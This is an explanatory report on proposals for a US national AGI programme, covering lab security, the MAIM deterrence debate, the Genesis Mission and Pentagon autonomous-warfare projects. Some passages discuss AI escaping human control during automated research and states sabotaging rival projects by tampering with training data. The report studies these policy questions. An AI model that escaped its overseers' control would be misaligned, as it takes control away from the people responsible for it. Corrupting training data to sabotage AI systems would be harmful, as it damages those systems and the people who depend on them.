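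Harris and Harris consider it almost certain that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American lab. Researchers at one lab joked that it was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because spies were probably taking everything. The brothers argue that a private lead is worth little if a rival can copy it, and that China may know more about the labs' latest work than the American government does, because American agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies. They also worry about sabotage. They toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers, who found a way to knock out a $2 billion site for at least six months on a budget of $20,000 to $30,000.

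Security is probably the strongest reason for involving the government, but a national project would be slow to provide it. Researchers at the RAND Corporation have defined five levels of AI security, the highest of which should withstand the most capable state attackers. One expert told Harris and Harris that reaching even the fourth level would take 18 months to two years, and that the fifth would almost certainly need new buildings. Many parts come from abroad. A single Taiwanese company makes about 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers, and most of the transformer substations that supply power contain Chinese components. Many of the labs' best researchers are Chinese citizens, so strict clearance rules could exclude some of the people the programme most needed. Gathering the leading research in one place would also give spies a single target, and the original Manhattan Project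 leaked to the Soviet Union.

Some of the fixes don't need a national project. According to one of the former soldiers, simple and inexpensive additions would block the cheapest versions of the $20,000 attack. The government could pay for these additions or require them of any company that trains frontier models.

Supporters expect the quickest gains in electricity supply. Energy specialists told Harris and Harris that a large new gas plant takes five to seven years to build, but could take just over two if the government cleared permit and supply problems. Harris and Harris propose choosing one site, exempting it from environmental rules, and building 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas turbines, enough for two to three million homes, while ignoring carbon emissions in the short term. The president could try to use the Defense Production Act to waive the environmental reviews.

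A White House official who had written such waivers warned the brothers that opponents could challenge them in court. Waivers also would not relieve equipment shortages. Manufacturers had already sold out of gas turbines, and a priority rating would not produce more. The brothers' story suggests that the government might not build faster than private companies. In December 2024, Energy Department officials told them that nobody could assemble more than one gigawatt of power at a single site within the next couple of years. Meanwhile, Elon Musk's company xAI was bringing in gas turbines to get a large data centre in Memphis running in record time. If permits are holding up construction, Congress could speed them up for every builder without creating an AGI programme.

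Finally, supporters argue that a technology this powerful should be accountable to elected officials rather than to a chief executive. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris he guessed that the company's leaders expected at most a minor penalty for bad security and feared losing the race if they slowed down to improve it. Kuiken described the choice as one between governments, telling Axios, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

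A secret programme is hard for the public to hold to account. During the Second World War, Congress paid for the atomic bomb without knowing what it was, and an AGI project hiding from Chinese spies would have similar reasons to tell lawmakers little. Harris and Harris recognise that ordinary checks and balances were not designed for this, and want arrangements like the nuclear chain of command to ensure that no one person can use the system alone. In the United States, however, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so a programme that copied that arrangement would move control from several competing chief executives to one president. The programme could instead require several people to agree, but none of the three plans spells out such a rule.

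### How much money the state would add

Chessen and Martell, writing in Lawfare, put the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending at $100 billion a year. That is a huge sum for a government research programme, but companies already spend far more on AI.

In March 2026 Chan put the AI spending that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had announced for the year at $650 billion. After the companies' first-quarter results the planned total was about $725 billion, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The total has since risen again. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

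At the $725 billion figure, the four companies would spend more than seven times Chessen and Martell's $100 billion estimate in a single year, and Amazon alone would spend twice the estimate. The estimate is a little low, because American output has passed $30 trillion a year and the wartime share of 0.4% would now be about $120 billion. The companies would still spend six times that amount.

The companies' total is capital spending, so it leaves out most salaries but includes Amazon's warehouses, data centres in other countries, and computers that run email and online shops, while the Manhattan Project's budget covered everything from land to wages and all went towards one weapon. The four companies are also rivals, so they duplicate much of each other's work. But even if only a third of their spending went on frontier AI, that would be more than $240 billion.

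Another $100 billion from a government would raise total investment by about 14%. Much of the money would go on the same chips, turbines and transformers that the companies are already trying to buy, so part of it would only push up prices. Public money would matter more if investors lost faith and the companies cut back, because a state programme could keep building without making a profit. It could also pay for work that brings companies little revenue, such as protecting a data centre against a foreign army's hackers. Harris and Harris's proposals for trial builds and safer parts are of this kind and would cost far less than a second Manhattan Project.

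## The case against a national race, and the alternatives offered

Even with enough money and electricity, the United States might be unable to finish a state programme, because a rival that feared the result could try to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes the commission's proposal mainly because of that danger. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale, one of the companies that stood to gain from the 2024 draft order.

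The three objected to an attempt to get so far ahead that every other country would have to obey, but not to competing with China. Six weeks before the paper came out, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The paper also calls for AI-enabled weapons and American chip factories.

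### Why they rejected a Manhattan Project

The authors compared three strategies. Under a hands-off approach, the government would put no limits on developers, chips or models. The authors thought this would give terrorists dangerous tools. Under a voluntary moratorium, countries would stop development once their models showed abilities such as hacking. The authors expected this to fail because armies want exactly those abilities and no country could check that the others had stopped. The third strategy was a single project to win a monopoly on advanced AI, and their example was the commission's proposal.

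They pictured a compound in the American desert, supplied with chips under the Defense Production Act and staffed by top researchers, many of them Chinese citizens. It would be visible to satellites and within range of missiles. They argued that China would not wait quietly to take orders from the winner, or to suffer the consequences if the Americans lost control of what they had built. This description fits Aschenbrenner's plan, which put researchers at a single secure site, better than the commission's, which relied on contracts with companies.

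The paper also argues that the project could end badly even if China did not interfere. It calls fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". If one AI system could do first-rate research at 100 times a person's speed, a developer running 10,000 copies would have the equivalent of a million researchers. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year, and people could not follow it closely enough to correct mistakes. The paper argues that a country running such a process at full speed would probably lose control of it. During the Second World War, when Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton what risk of igniting the atmosphere was acceptable, Compton set the limit at three in a million. The paper suggests that a government afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk of more than one in ten.

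A diagram in the paper shows the project's possible outcomes. If China sabotages the project, the conflict escalates. If the United States pulls ahead and loses control, everybody dies. If the United States keeps control and builds a decisive weapon, it crushes China. If it keeps control but gets no such weapon, the conflict still escalates, because China has seen it try to dominate the world. The same branches apply if China pulls ahead, except that its weapon crushes the United States. The paper calls extreme escalation the typical outcome but gives no probabilities for the branches.

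### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

As an alternative, "Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. The Soviet Union and the United States each knew that launching a nuclear attack would lead to the destruction of its own cities. Under MAIM, each government would know that a bid for AI dominance would lead its rivals to sabotage the project.

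Intelligence agencies would start by spying on developers' messages to learn what a rival was building. If the project looked threatening, they would sabotage it secretly, perhaps by getting an insider to tamper with the training data or by making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the developer might not notice the sabotage. Next would come open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, according to the paper.

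Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had already proposed enforcing limits by attack in 2023, when he called for an international halt to frontier development and wrote that the countries taking part should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that such a scheme assumes outsiders can recognise a dangerous level of progress and stop it in time. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe that MAIM needs no treaty to begin, because governments can already sabotage each other's projects and only have to recognise this.

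"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the standoff would need maintenance. It recommends that governments make clear which kinds of attack would follow which kinds of behaviour, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also recommends that they build large data centres far from cities, develop better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. Inspections would help governments tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. The paper suggests that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site was following the rules, which would protect trade secrets.

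Governments would also agree not to fortify their data centres, on the model of the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that both remained vulnerable. Putting a huge data centre underground would be difficult anyway. The paper estimates that construction would take three to five times as long and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened.

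This conflicts with the strongest argument for a state programme, which is security. Harris and Harris wanted defences that could keep out the best foreign spies, but under MAIM the most alarming project is one that rivals can neither see into nor damage. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose bringing developers up to the highest of RAND's five security levels. The MAIM paper also proposes keeping model weights from terrorists, so developers would need defences that stopped criminals but not the Chinese state.

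### Would a national project provoke an attack?

People can accept the case against a national project without thinking that MAIM is a good remedy. The case rests on four premises:

1. A country could not hide a project to build superintelligence.
2. Rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival.
3. Rivals could disrupt it.
4. Rivals would choose to disrupt it.

If all four are true, a national project would bring sabotage, and perhaps war, before it brought any lasting lead.

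A project of the size supporters want would be hard to hide, because gigawatt data centres are large and give off a lot of heat. But a photograph of the building would not show what the computers inside are doing, and a site training a dangerous model may look the same as one answering customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks and colleagues admit in the MAIM paper. They think that one undisclosed flaw in iPhones, or in the office messaging service Slack, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A national project would presumably try to fix such flaws first. Rivals would then know that the project existed but not how close it was to success, and they might attack too early.

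Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, not a particular flaw of MAIM. This is an incomplete defence of MAIM, which depends on rivals seeing enough to know when to act, but it does support the case against racing.

Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. Automated research could turn a small American lead into a decisive one, and an AI that escaped American control would threaten China too. But even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon before China could launch any. Delaney points out that China could keep its launch systems off outside networks, and that an attack that missed dozens of warheads would still leave American cities at risk.

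RAND researchers have raised the most sustained doubts about the threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which restates and extends a commentary he wrote with his colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, Michael Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, faster in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its practical use. If so, no single moment would give one country control over the rest. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not expect such a moment either and see the competition as gradual.

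Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most leading AI companies plan to automate their own research, and that governments can't stake their security on the hope that the companies are wrong. Chinese views could also change. If Washington announced a national programme to acquire AGI first, Beijing would have a new reason to think the United States was seeking a decisive advantage.

Whether rivals could disrupt the project depends partly on its layout. Mazarr and his colleagues wrote that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that much of the hardware sits in a few enormous sites, that security is lax at most labs, and that a powerful state could easily interrupt the supply of chips. The figure of hundreds fits a private industry spread across a country, but a centralised national project would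 have far fewer targets. The former soldiers told the Harris brothers how cheaply they could disable a large data centre, but they were one team looking at one site, and the damage would have to last to disrupt the project. The United States could divide training among many locations or move some of it underground, although both would slow it down.

The weakest premise is that rivals would attack, at least if that means using missiles. Delaney estimates a roughly 60% chance that China would set American AI back by six months or more through attacks of some kind, if it expected to lose its power otherwise. But China would have to fear American retaliation, and it might count on copying American models instead. It would also have no obvious moment to act if the United States expanded its computing power gradually.

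Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague warnings can still deter. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would need to be. They also compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That action shows that governments do attack dangerous projects, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond. The 2025 paper notes that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They decided against it, although China did not yet have a bomb. Secret sabotage is much easier to imagine, since intelligence and cyber agencies already prepare for it and some of it might go undetected.

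Delaney also estimates that the United States would be about 60% likely to back down after such attacks. Multiplying his three figures gives a chance of about 25% that Chinese threats and sabotage would hold back American AI. The same figures imply a 42% chance that China attacks at all, so a national race is more likely to provoke an attack than MAIM is to work. They also imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States carries on, which is where war seems most likely. These are one analyst's judgements, and he says that China's decision would depend partly on how it expected the United States to respond.

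### Threats or resilience

Mazarr and his colleagues thought MAIM itself would be dangerous. Each side would watch the other with an intensity "verging on paranoia", and could start a war over something it had misunderstood. They also doubted the threat would deter anyone. A country would lose its programme whether it gave it up or an enemy destroyed it, so it might as well keep going and hope to finish before the attack.

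Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that kept going. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection, and specific threats against fully automated research might push it towards safer methods. They also point out that MAIM, unlike mutual assured destruction, does not rely on retaliation. A country would act before the dangerous system existed, so it would not matter whether anyone could prove who had done it.

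David Abecassis, another critic, thinks automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections range from months to years. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one of two countries that are probably only months apart could get that far ahead.

Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is nearly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, gather better intelligence on those programmes and keep investing so that neither fell far behind. Each would also spread out and protect its data centres and prepare its power grids, hospitals and other essential services for AI-enabled attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race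 or slowing it.

Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little to rely on promises. His plan also includes the protective measures that the MAIM paper warns against. If AI advances gradually, protected data centres would reassure everybody, because no one could gain much by striking first. But if one country could suddenly leap ahead, its rivals would see those defences as a way to hold them off until it was too late. The two sides therefore disagree about policy largely because they disagree about how fast AI will improve once it can do its own research.

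### Does the comparison with the bomb mislead?

Supporters and opponents of a national project both draw analogies to nuclear history. Rebecca Gibbons's *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) argues that these analogies are misdirecting American AI policy. Writing in War on the Rocks, Gibbons accepts one part of the comparison, that a great deal depends on one person. The president alone can launch American nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a powerful model.

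However, a missile can kill within half an hour of the order, while a released model does damage later, when people around the world use it to do things such as design a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Atomic bombs were never released for the public to use and improve. Supporters of a state programme could answer that the government would keep its best model to itself, as it kept the bomb, but this would work only until companies or other countries released an equally good one.

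An opinion article in Mint objects that the Manhattan Project and AI development are "polar opposites" in the most important respect, who was in charge. The American government started the bomb project, ran it, understood the science and afterwards kept control of the technology at home, whereas companies lead in AI. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, likewise concluded that it was too late for governments to monopolise AI.

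CSIS offers the best reply, which is that the Army did not supply the scientific breakthroughs in the 1940s either. It supported work that scientists had begun, and it could do something similar for AI companies. But the atomic bomb was not a commercial product in 1942, whereas a government that stepped in now would have to deal with shareholders and millions of customers. Taking over American companies would also not remove the technology from the rest of the world. Nuclear history is more useful as a guide to controlling materials. Advanced chips, unlike models, cannot be copied, so Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to track them as carefully as enriched uranium.

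The word "race" may mislead as well. A country either has a working bomb or it doesn't, whereas AI improves by degrees. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article from 2026, puts the American lead over Chinese models at only two or three months and argues that no threshold would give either country a permanent advantage. People who expect AI to automate its own research will not be convinced, because they think such a threshold lies ahead and a lead of a few months could be decisive when a country reaches it.

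The historian Tooze (2026) argues more broadly in *Against historic normalization* that people who are uncertain about the future turn to history and usually come away with a reassuring story in which governments managed the nuclear arms race and the West won the Cold War. MAIM follows this pattern, beginning with a terrifying race and ending in a standoff like the one the world survived. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the parallel with mutual assured destruction is a teaching device and that their argument rests on the particular features of AI. That is a fair reply on the logic, but they still have no example of a standoff in which governments stayed at peace while regularly sabotaging each other's most important projects.

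In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) draw a different lesson from nuclear weapons. They argue that governing AI at home is the harder and more urgent task, and should come before trying to build international agreements.

### An Apollo programme instead

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, wanted the United States to run an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but without its secrecy or military purpose. They thought a secret project would concentrate power and make the public distrust AI. They cited nuclear power as a warning. By their count, it has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet it lost public support, partly because people associated it with nuclear weapons. High construction costs also held nuclear power back, so the example supports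 their argument less than they suggest.

They also doubted that the United States would win a contest in building power plants and data centres, since China was adding electricity generation five times as fast. They preferred the Apollo programme, a civilian project that worked in public and produced technology for many uses. An Apollo-style programme for AGI would spend money on:

- teaching people to use AI, and local offices to help small businesses adopt it, like those that advise American farmers
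- applications in education, health care, public services and cyber defence
- research into kinds of AI that companies neglect, in case China finds a better method
- safety research and testing, and protection of expensive models against theft
- national collections of data, including records of how experts solve problems
- new power supplies, especially nuclear plants
- diplomacy with China to prevent a dangerous escalation

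Some of these would fill gaps. Companies have little reason to pay for research that their competitors could use, or to advise a small shop on which software it needs. But the programme could fail because it would have seven aims, whereas Apollo had one that everyone could recognise, landing people on the Moon. Congress could cut any part of the programme without seeming to abandon the whole, and no single event would show that it had worked. Even Apollo's popularity had limits. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing.

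Openness would also be hard to combine with security. Chessen and Martell want to spread AI widely while protecting the most valuable models as national assets, so officials would have to decide what to share as the technology changed. A peaceful label might not reassure Beijing either, because the programme would still try to build AGI and keep America in the lead. Apollo was itself part of a race with the Soviet Union. But an open programme would let rivals see more of what it was doing, which would reduce the risk that they attacked because of a wrong guess. Chessen later co-wrote *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a "global security architecture" to keep relations among competitors stable. He seems to have decided that a better kind of national programme would not be enough by itself.

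### Would a race among companies be safer?

Hendrycks and colleagues write that large companies are already funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" that eventually aim to build superintelligence. If China fears what a superintelligence could do to it, who owns the data centre makes little difference. The American government could buy or seize the system, and an AI that escaped a private company's control would be just as dangerous as one that escaped a government's.

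American officials have also made it hard for outsiders to treat the private race as merely commercial. Trump's 2025 action plan describes the country as racing "to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that in military AI "speed wins", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Executives use similar language. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in an essay calling for slower development that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*).

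Mazarr sees no sign that the private race, despite the speed of investment, has so far convinced Washington or Beijing that it faces imminent defeat. One possible reason is that AI is improving gradually, in which case a state programme might not cause alarm either. Another is that companies sell their models widely and Chinese developers are only months behind. A secret state programme that kept its results for the army would remove that reassurance.

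A state programme would add some danger, especially if it were secret, concentrated in a few places and openly aimed at dominance. It would be a clearer target than a company, because an attack on a commercial data centre would also cut off ordinary customers, perhaps including some in the attacker's own country. Public money for safer data centre parts or for safety research would have few of these effects. Most of the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, whoever runs it, so the risk of escalation is a better reason to slow that race than to leave it to companies.

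A state programme could be safer in one respect, because a government that ran the work could stop it and could promise other governments that it had. If several competing companies did the work, Washington would first need the legal power to make them all stop. Delaney treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, but acknowledges that private companies make many of the key choices. He expects the government to take a more active role if China starts attacking, so Washington might take control of the private race only after sabotage had begun.

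## The Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's autonomous warfare plans

By December 2026 the US government had started a large scientific programme, the Genesis Mission, and several military programmes, mostly for drones and other partly autonomous weapons. It still had no programme to build AGI. Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, although the military programmes are closer to what the 2024 draft order described.

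### The Genesis platform

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put the Energy Department in charge. The department inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, so comparing the two projects has some historical basis. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" to link the national laboratories' supercomputers, federal scientific data, AI models trained on that data, and laboratories where robots carry out experiments.

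Suppose a team wants a magnet that needs no rare-earth metals. A model trained on decades of federal measurements would propose thousands of candidate materials, and the team would simulate them on a supercomputer and discard most. A robotic laboratory would make and test the rest, and the team would feed the results back into the model. Scientists can already do each step separately, and the platform should let them run the whole cycle in one place. Darío Gil, the Energy Department under secretary who directs the mission, calls the idea "an internet of science", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

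Gil answers to Chris Wright, the energy secretary. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. Part of the mission continues older work under a new name. Hendrix noted that the Energy Department announced a similar plan in 2024, under Biden, to coordinate its laboratories' supercomputers and combine their data.

Trump set Wright a series of deadlines:

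- 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges of national importance
- 90 days to identify the computers the mission could use
- 120 days to choose the first datasets and models
- 240 days to review which laboratories could run experiments directed by AI
- 270 days, or until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge

The department had unveiled the platform and prepared hundreds of datasets for AI by the mission's first anniversary, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Gil said that a "huge amount of effort" remained, because putting data on a website does not make it fit for training a model. Many scientific instruments also needed upgrading.

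Companies take part through agreements with the department, which must set rules on who owns inventions, including those from experiments that an AI system directed. About 70 organisations had joined the mission's consortium by November 2026, up from about 40 in July.

### Money promised and money voted

Trump's order depends on money from Congress. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in the 2027 budget year, which began in October 2026, but both chambers rejected the request. In November the Senate's appropriations committee published a draft that would cap Genesis-related work in three of the department's offices at about $467.8 million. The two figures do not cover exactly the same work, but the draft is far below what the administration wanted. A stopgap law that expired on 11 December held the department to the previous year's budget.

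The announced sums are much larger. FedScoop reported that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and companies have promised another $2.5 billion. Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission, so the agencies presumably found most of their share in research money they already had. If so, they either relabeled existing projects or took money from other work. Some reports accused Gil's office of taking money from other work, which he disputed in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

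The companies contribute computing time, access to models and similar help. The value of these contributions depends on the prices the companies assign to them, and an hour on an otherwise idle machine costs its owner much less than the list price. The total has grown quickly, and the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025), an official page updated since its publication, put partner commitments at more than $800 million in July 2026.

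Japan is the mission's first foreign partner. CoinGeek, citing the news agency UPI, reported in mid-2026 that the mission would have a $1 billion budget, half of it from the Japanese government. Japan would also contribute expertise in quantum technology, nuclear fusion and biotechnology in return for access to American data. The $1 billion total is hard to reconcile with the sums Gil gave in November, so the figure may cover only a joint American and Japanese programme.

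Even if the agencies and companies spent the whole $7.5 billion in one year, that would be only 7.5% of the $100 billion a year that Chessen and Martell gave as the modern equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak spending. Gil told FedScoop that a lack of money was keeping the mission from having as much impact as it should.

### First results, and how much is military

Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that the Energy Department announced its first $320 million in December 2025, mostly for its own laboratories. A wider competition then drew more than 5,000 proposals, the most the department had ever received, and Black Engineer's *Genesis Mission highlights research advancements* counted 33 national challenges by the end of the year. In July 2026 the department chose nearly 300 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission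 Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) put the first-year total at 297, including 12 newly chosen for a second phase that share $159 million, or about $13 million each.

Most of the projects were therefore only a few months old at the first anniversary, and there were few results to judge. In one of the better-described examples, scientists at Oak Ridge connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that generates variations of a piece of code for researchers to test, to the laboratory's Frontier supercomputer. They wanted scientific programs to run faster and use less energy. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the laboratory, told MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery* that work which "could take months or even potentially years" took days. His team had to define the goals carefully and reward correct code as well as fast code,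 and experts still have to test the results before anyone uses them. The time saving is one researcher's estimate and applies to research tools, so any discoveries would come later.

Gil's larger aim is to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Americans spend about $1 trillion a year on research and development, so success would be worth far more than the mission costs. But productivity in science is hard to measure. Trump asked for an annual report on the mission's scientific advances, publications and prototypes, among other things. Publications are a poor measure, because AI makes papers quicker to write whether or not they contain anything new. Gil has also named the creation of frontier models for science as a sign of progress, but building them would not show that research had become more productive.

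Little of the Genesis Mission's published work is military. National security is one of its five themes, alongside energy, nuclear science, advanced technology and health. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, is also taking part. But ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* describes work on fusion power, geothermal heat, enzymes, particle physics and operating particle accelerators. Two of the projects, one on extracting rare-earth metals and one on designing chips that survive extreme cold and radiation, could clearly help the armed forces, though neither has a stated military purpose. The laboratories also do classified work, which would not appear in a list of public awards.

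### The Pentagon's seven priority projects

The closest thing to the plural "Manhattan Projects" of the 2024 draft came from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, on 9 January 2026. He issued three memoranda that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). One was an AI strategy, in which the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, repeated the goal of "dominance" from Trump's order of January 2025. It included seven "pace-setting projects", which AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications, listed by name:

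- Swarm Forge runs competitions to find and test tactics for fighting with drone swarms and against them.
- Agent Network develops AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) to help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
- Ender's Foundry builds simulations that use AI.
- Open Arsenal is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Breaking Defense thought this might mean updating weapons' software to counter newly discovered enemy technology.
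- Project Grant is the one that Breaking Defense called the most mysteriously described.
- GenAI.mil is a website that gives staff access to commercial AI models.
- Enterprise Agents covers the department's administrative work.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the projects as a way around the department's usual bureaucratic cycles. Each has a tight timetable, measurable goals and one accountable leader, whose authority is similar to what Groves had over the bomb. But there are seven leaders, and their tasks range from drone tactics to office software. The projects also depend on what Congress gives the department, because a memorandum can't appropriate money.

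GenAI.mil was the quickest to produce a result. Hegseth announced it in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and in January he added Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He also gave each part of the department 30 days to catalogue its data, including intelligence, for use in AI.

In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum telling the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt the best models quickly from several companies. He also called for high-security computing sites and a reserve of outside experts, and told Hegseth to update the Pentagon's directive on weapons that select or attack targets with little human involvement, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Buying from several companies makes the armed forces less dependent on any one of them, and the Pentagon's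 dispute with Anthropic had made that dependence a greater concern. Aschenbrenner had predicted nearly the opposite, a merged national laboratory.

### Project Meridian

Hegseth announced his next set of plans on 30 September 2026, in a speech to junior officers and enlisted leaders at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. They included Project Meridian, a study of which technologies the armed forces will need for future wars. Its co-directors are Musk, who runs SpaceX; Palmer Luckey, who co-founded the weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives.

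They have 120 days, until 28 January 2027, to produce a public report with a classified annex. The study covers AI, autonomy, robotics, biotechnology and directed energy (weapons such as lasers), in settings ranging from underground warfare to the space between the Earth and the Moon. It must also propose ways to develop, test and field what it recommends. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, will commission the work through a partner organisation not named in Hegseth's memo, according to Stanciuc (2026), *Musk, Luckey and Gingrich get 120 days to map America’s future wars*.

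Luckey told Axios, according to Interfax-Ukraine, that the group should think about wars in 2030, 2050 and even 2100, and about what the country should build now to avoid them or have the advantage in them. The group is unlikely to be able to say much about the weapons of 2100 in four months. The earlier decades are a more realistic subject, and they are also where the directors' companies have the most to sell.

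### Project Agincourt and the new command

Project Agincourt's task is to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command (AUTOWARCOM), led by a four-star officer, by 1 October 2027. The project is named after the 1415 battle in which English longbows defeated French knights. Bowman (2026), in *Hegseth speech leans on culture war flashpoints*, a report for NPR, compared the longbows to drones.

This would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. A combatant command directs forces from several services, either in one region, as Central Command does in the Middle East, or for one function. The Army, Navy, Air Force and other services train the troops and buy nearly all the equipment. Special Operations Command is an exception because it has its own budget and can make its own purchases. Hegseth wants similar powers, which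 he calls "service-like authorities", for autonomous weapons.

The office that runs Agincourt is older than the project. Hegseth set it up on 29 June 2026 through the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), to bring together most of the department's drone work. It answers to the deputy secretary, Steven Feinberg. Owen West, who heads the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, is its "chief executive", and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, is its "chief operating officer".

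National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists their tasks: planning the command, recommending how the services should shift their spending, working with the services on staffing, and trying out a new way of buying. The services will probably keep most of the purchasing money. They also keep the big aircraft programmes, according to the Russian news site Newsinfo. These include the Air Force's drone fighters, of which it plans to buy at least 500 by 2032.

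Hegseth calls the new way of buying "warfighting acquisition". Normally a service writes down what it needs, asks Congress for money, holds a competition and takes delivery years later. Under the new method, units would test products alongside the engineers who made them, and the Pentagon would buy more of whatever worked. In an open letter in October, West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems to expand and which to cut, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Commanders in the Pacific and Europe could choose different mixes of systems.

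The Pentagon already buys some drones this way. In September the Utah start-up Vector finished fourth among the long-range entrants in a Pentagon competition and won an order for 5,000 drones, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.

On 1 October the Army's acting secretary ordered a new Army command for autonomous systems and told units to have drones for tasks such as scouting, clearing obstacles and carrying supplies by the 2028 budget year. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also set up its own component of AUTOWARCOM.

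### What Congress still has to decide

Trump can create the command without a vote, as he did when he re-established Space Command in 2019, provided he notifies Congress within 60 days. But the Senate must confirm its four-star commander, and giving it its own budget and purchasing powers may need a new law. Without those powers, the command could still depend on the services for its equipment.

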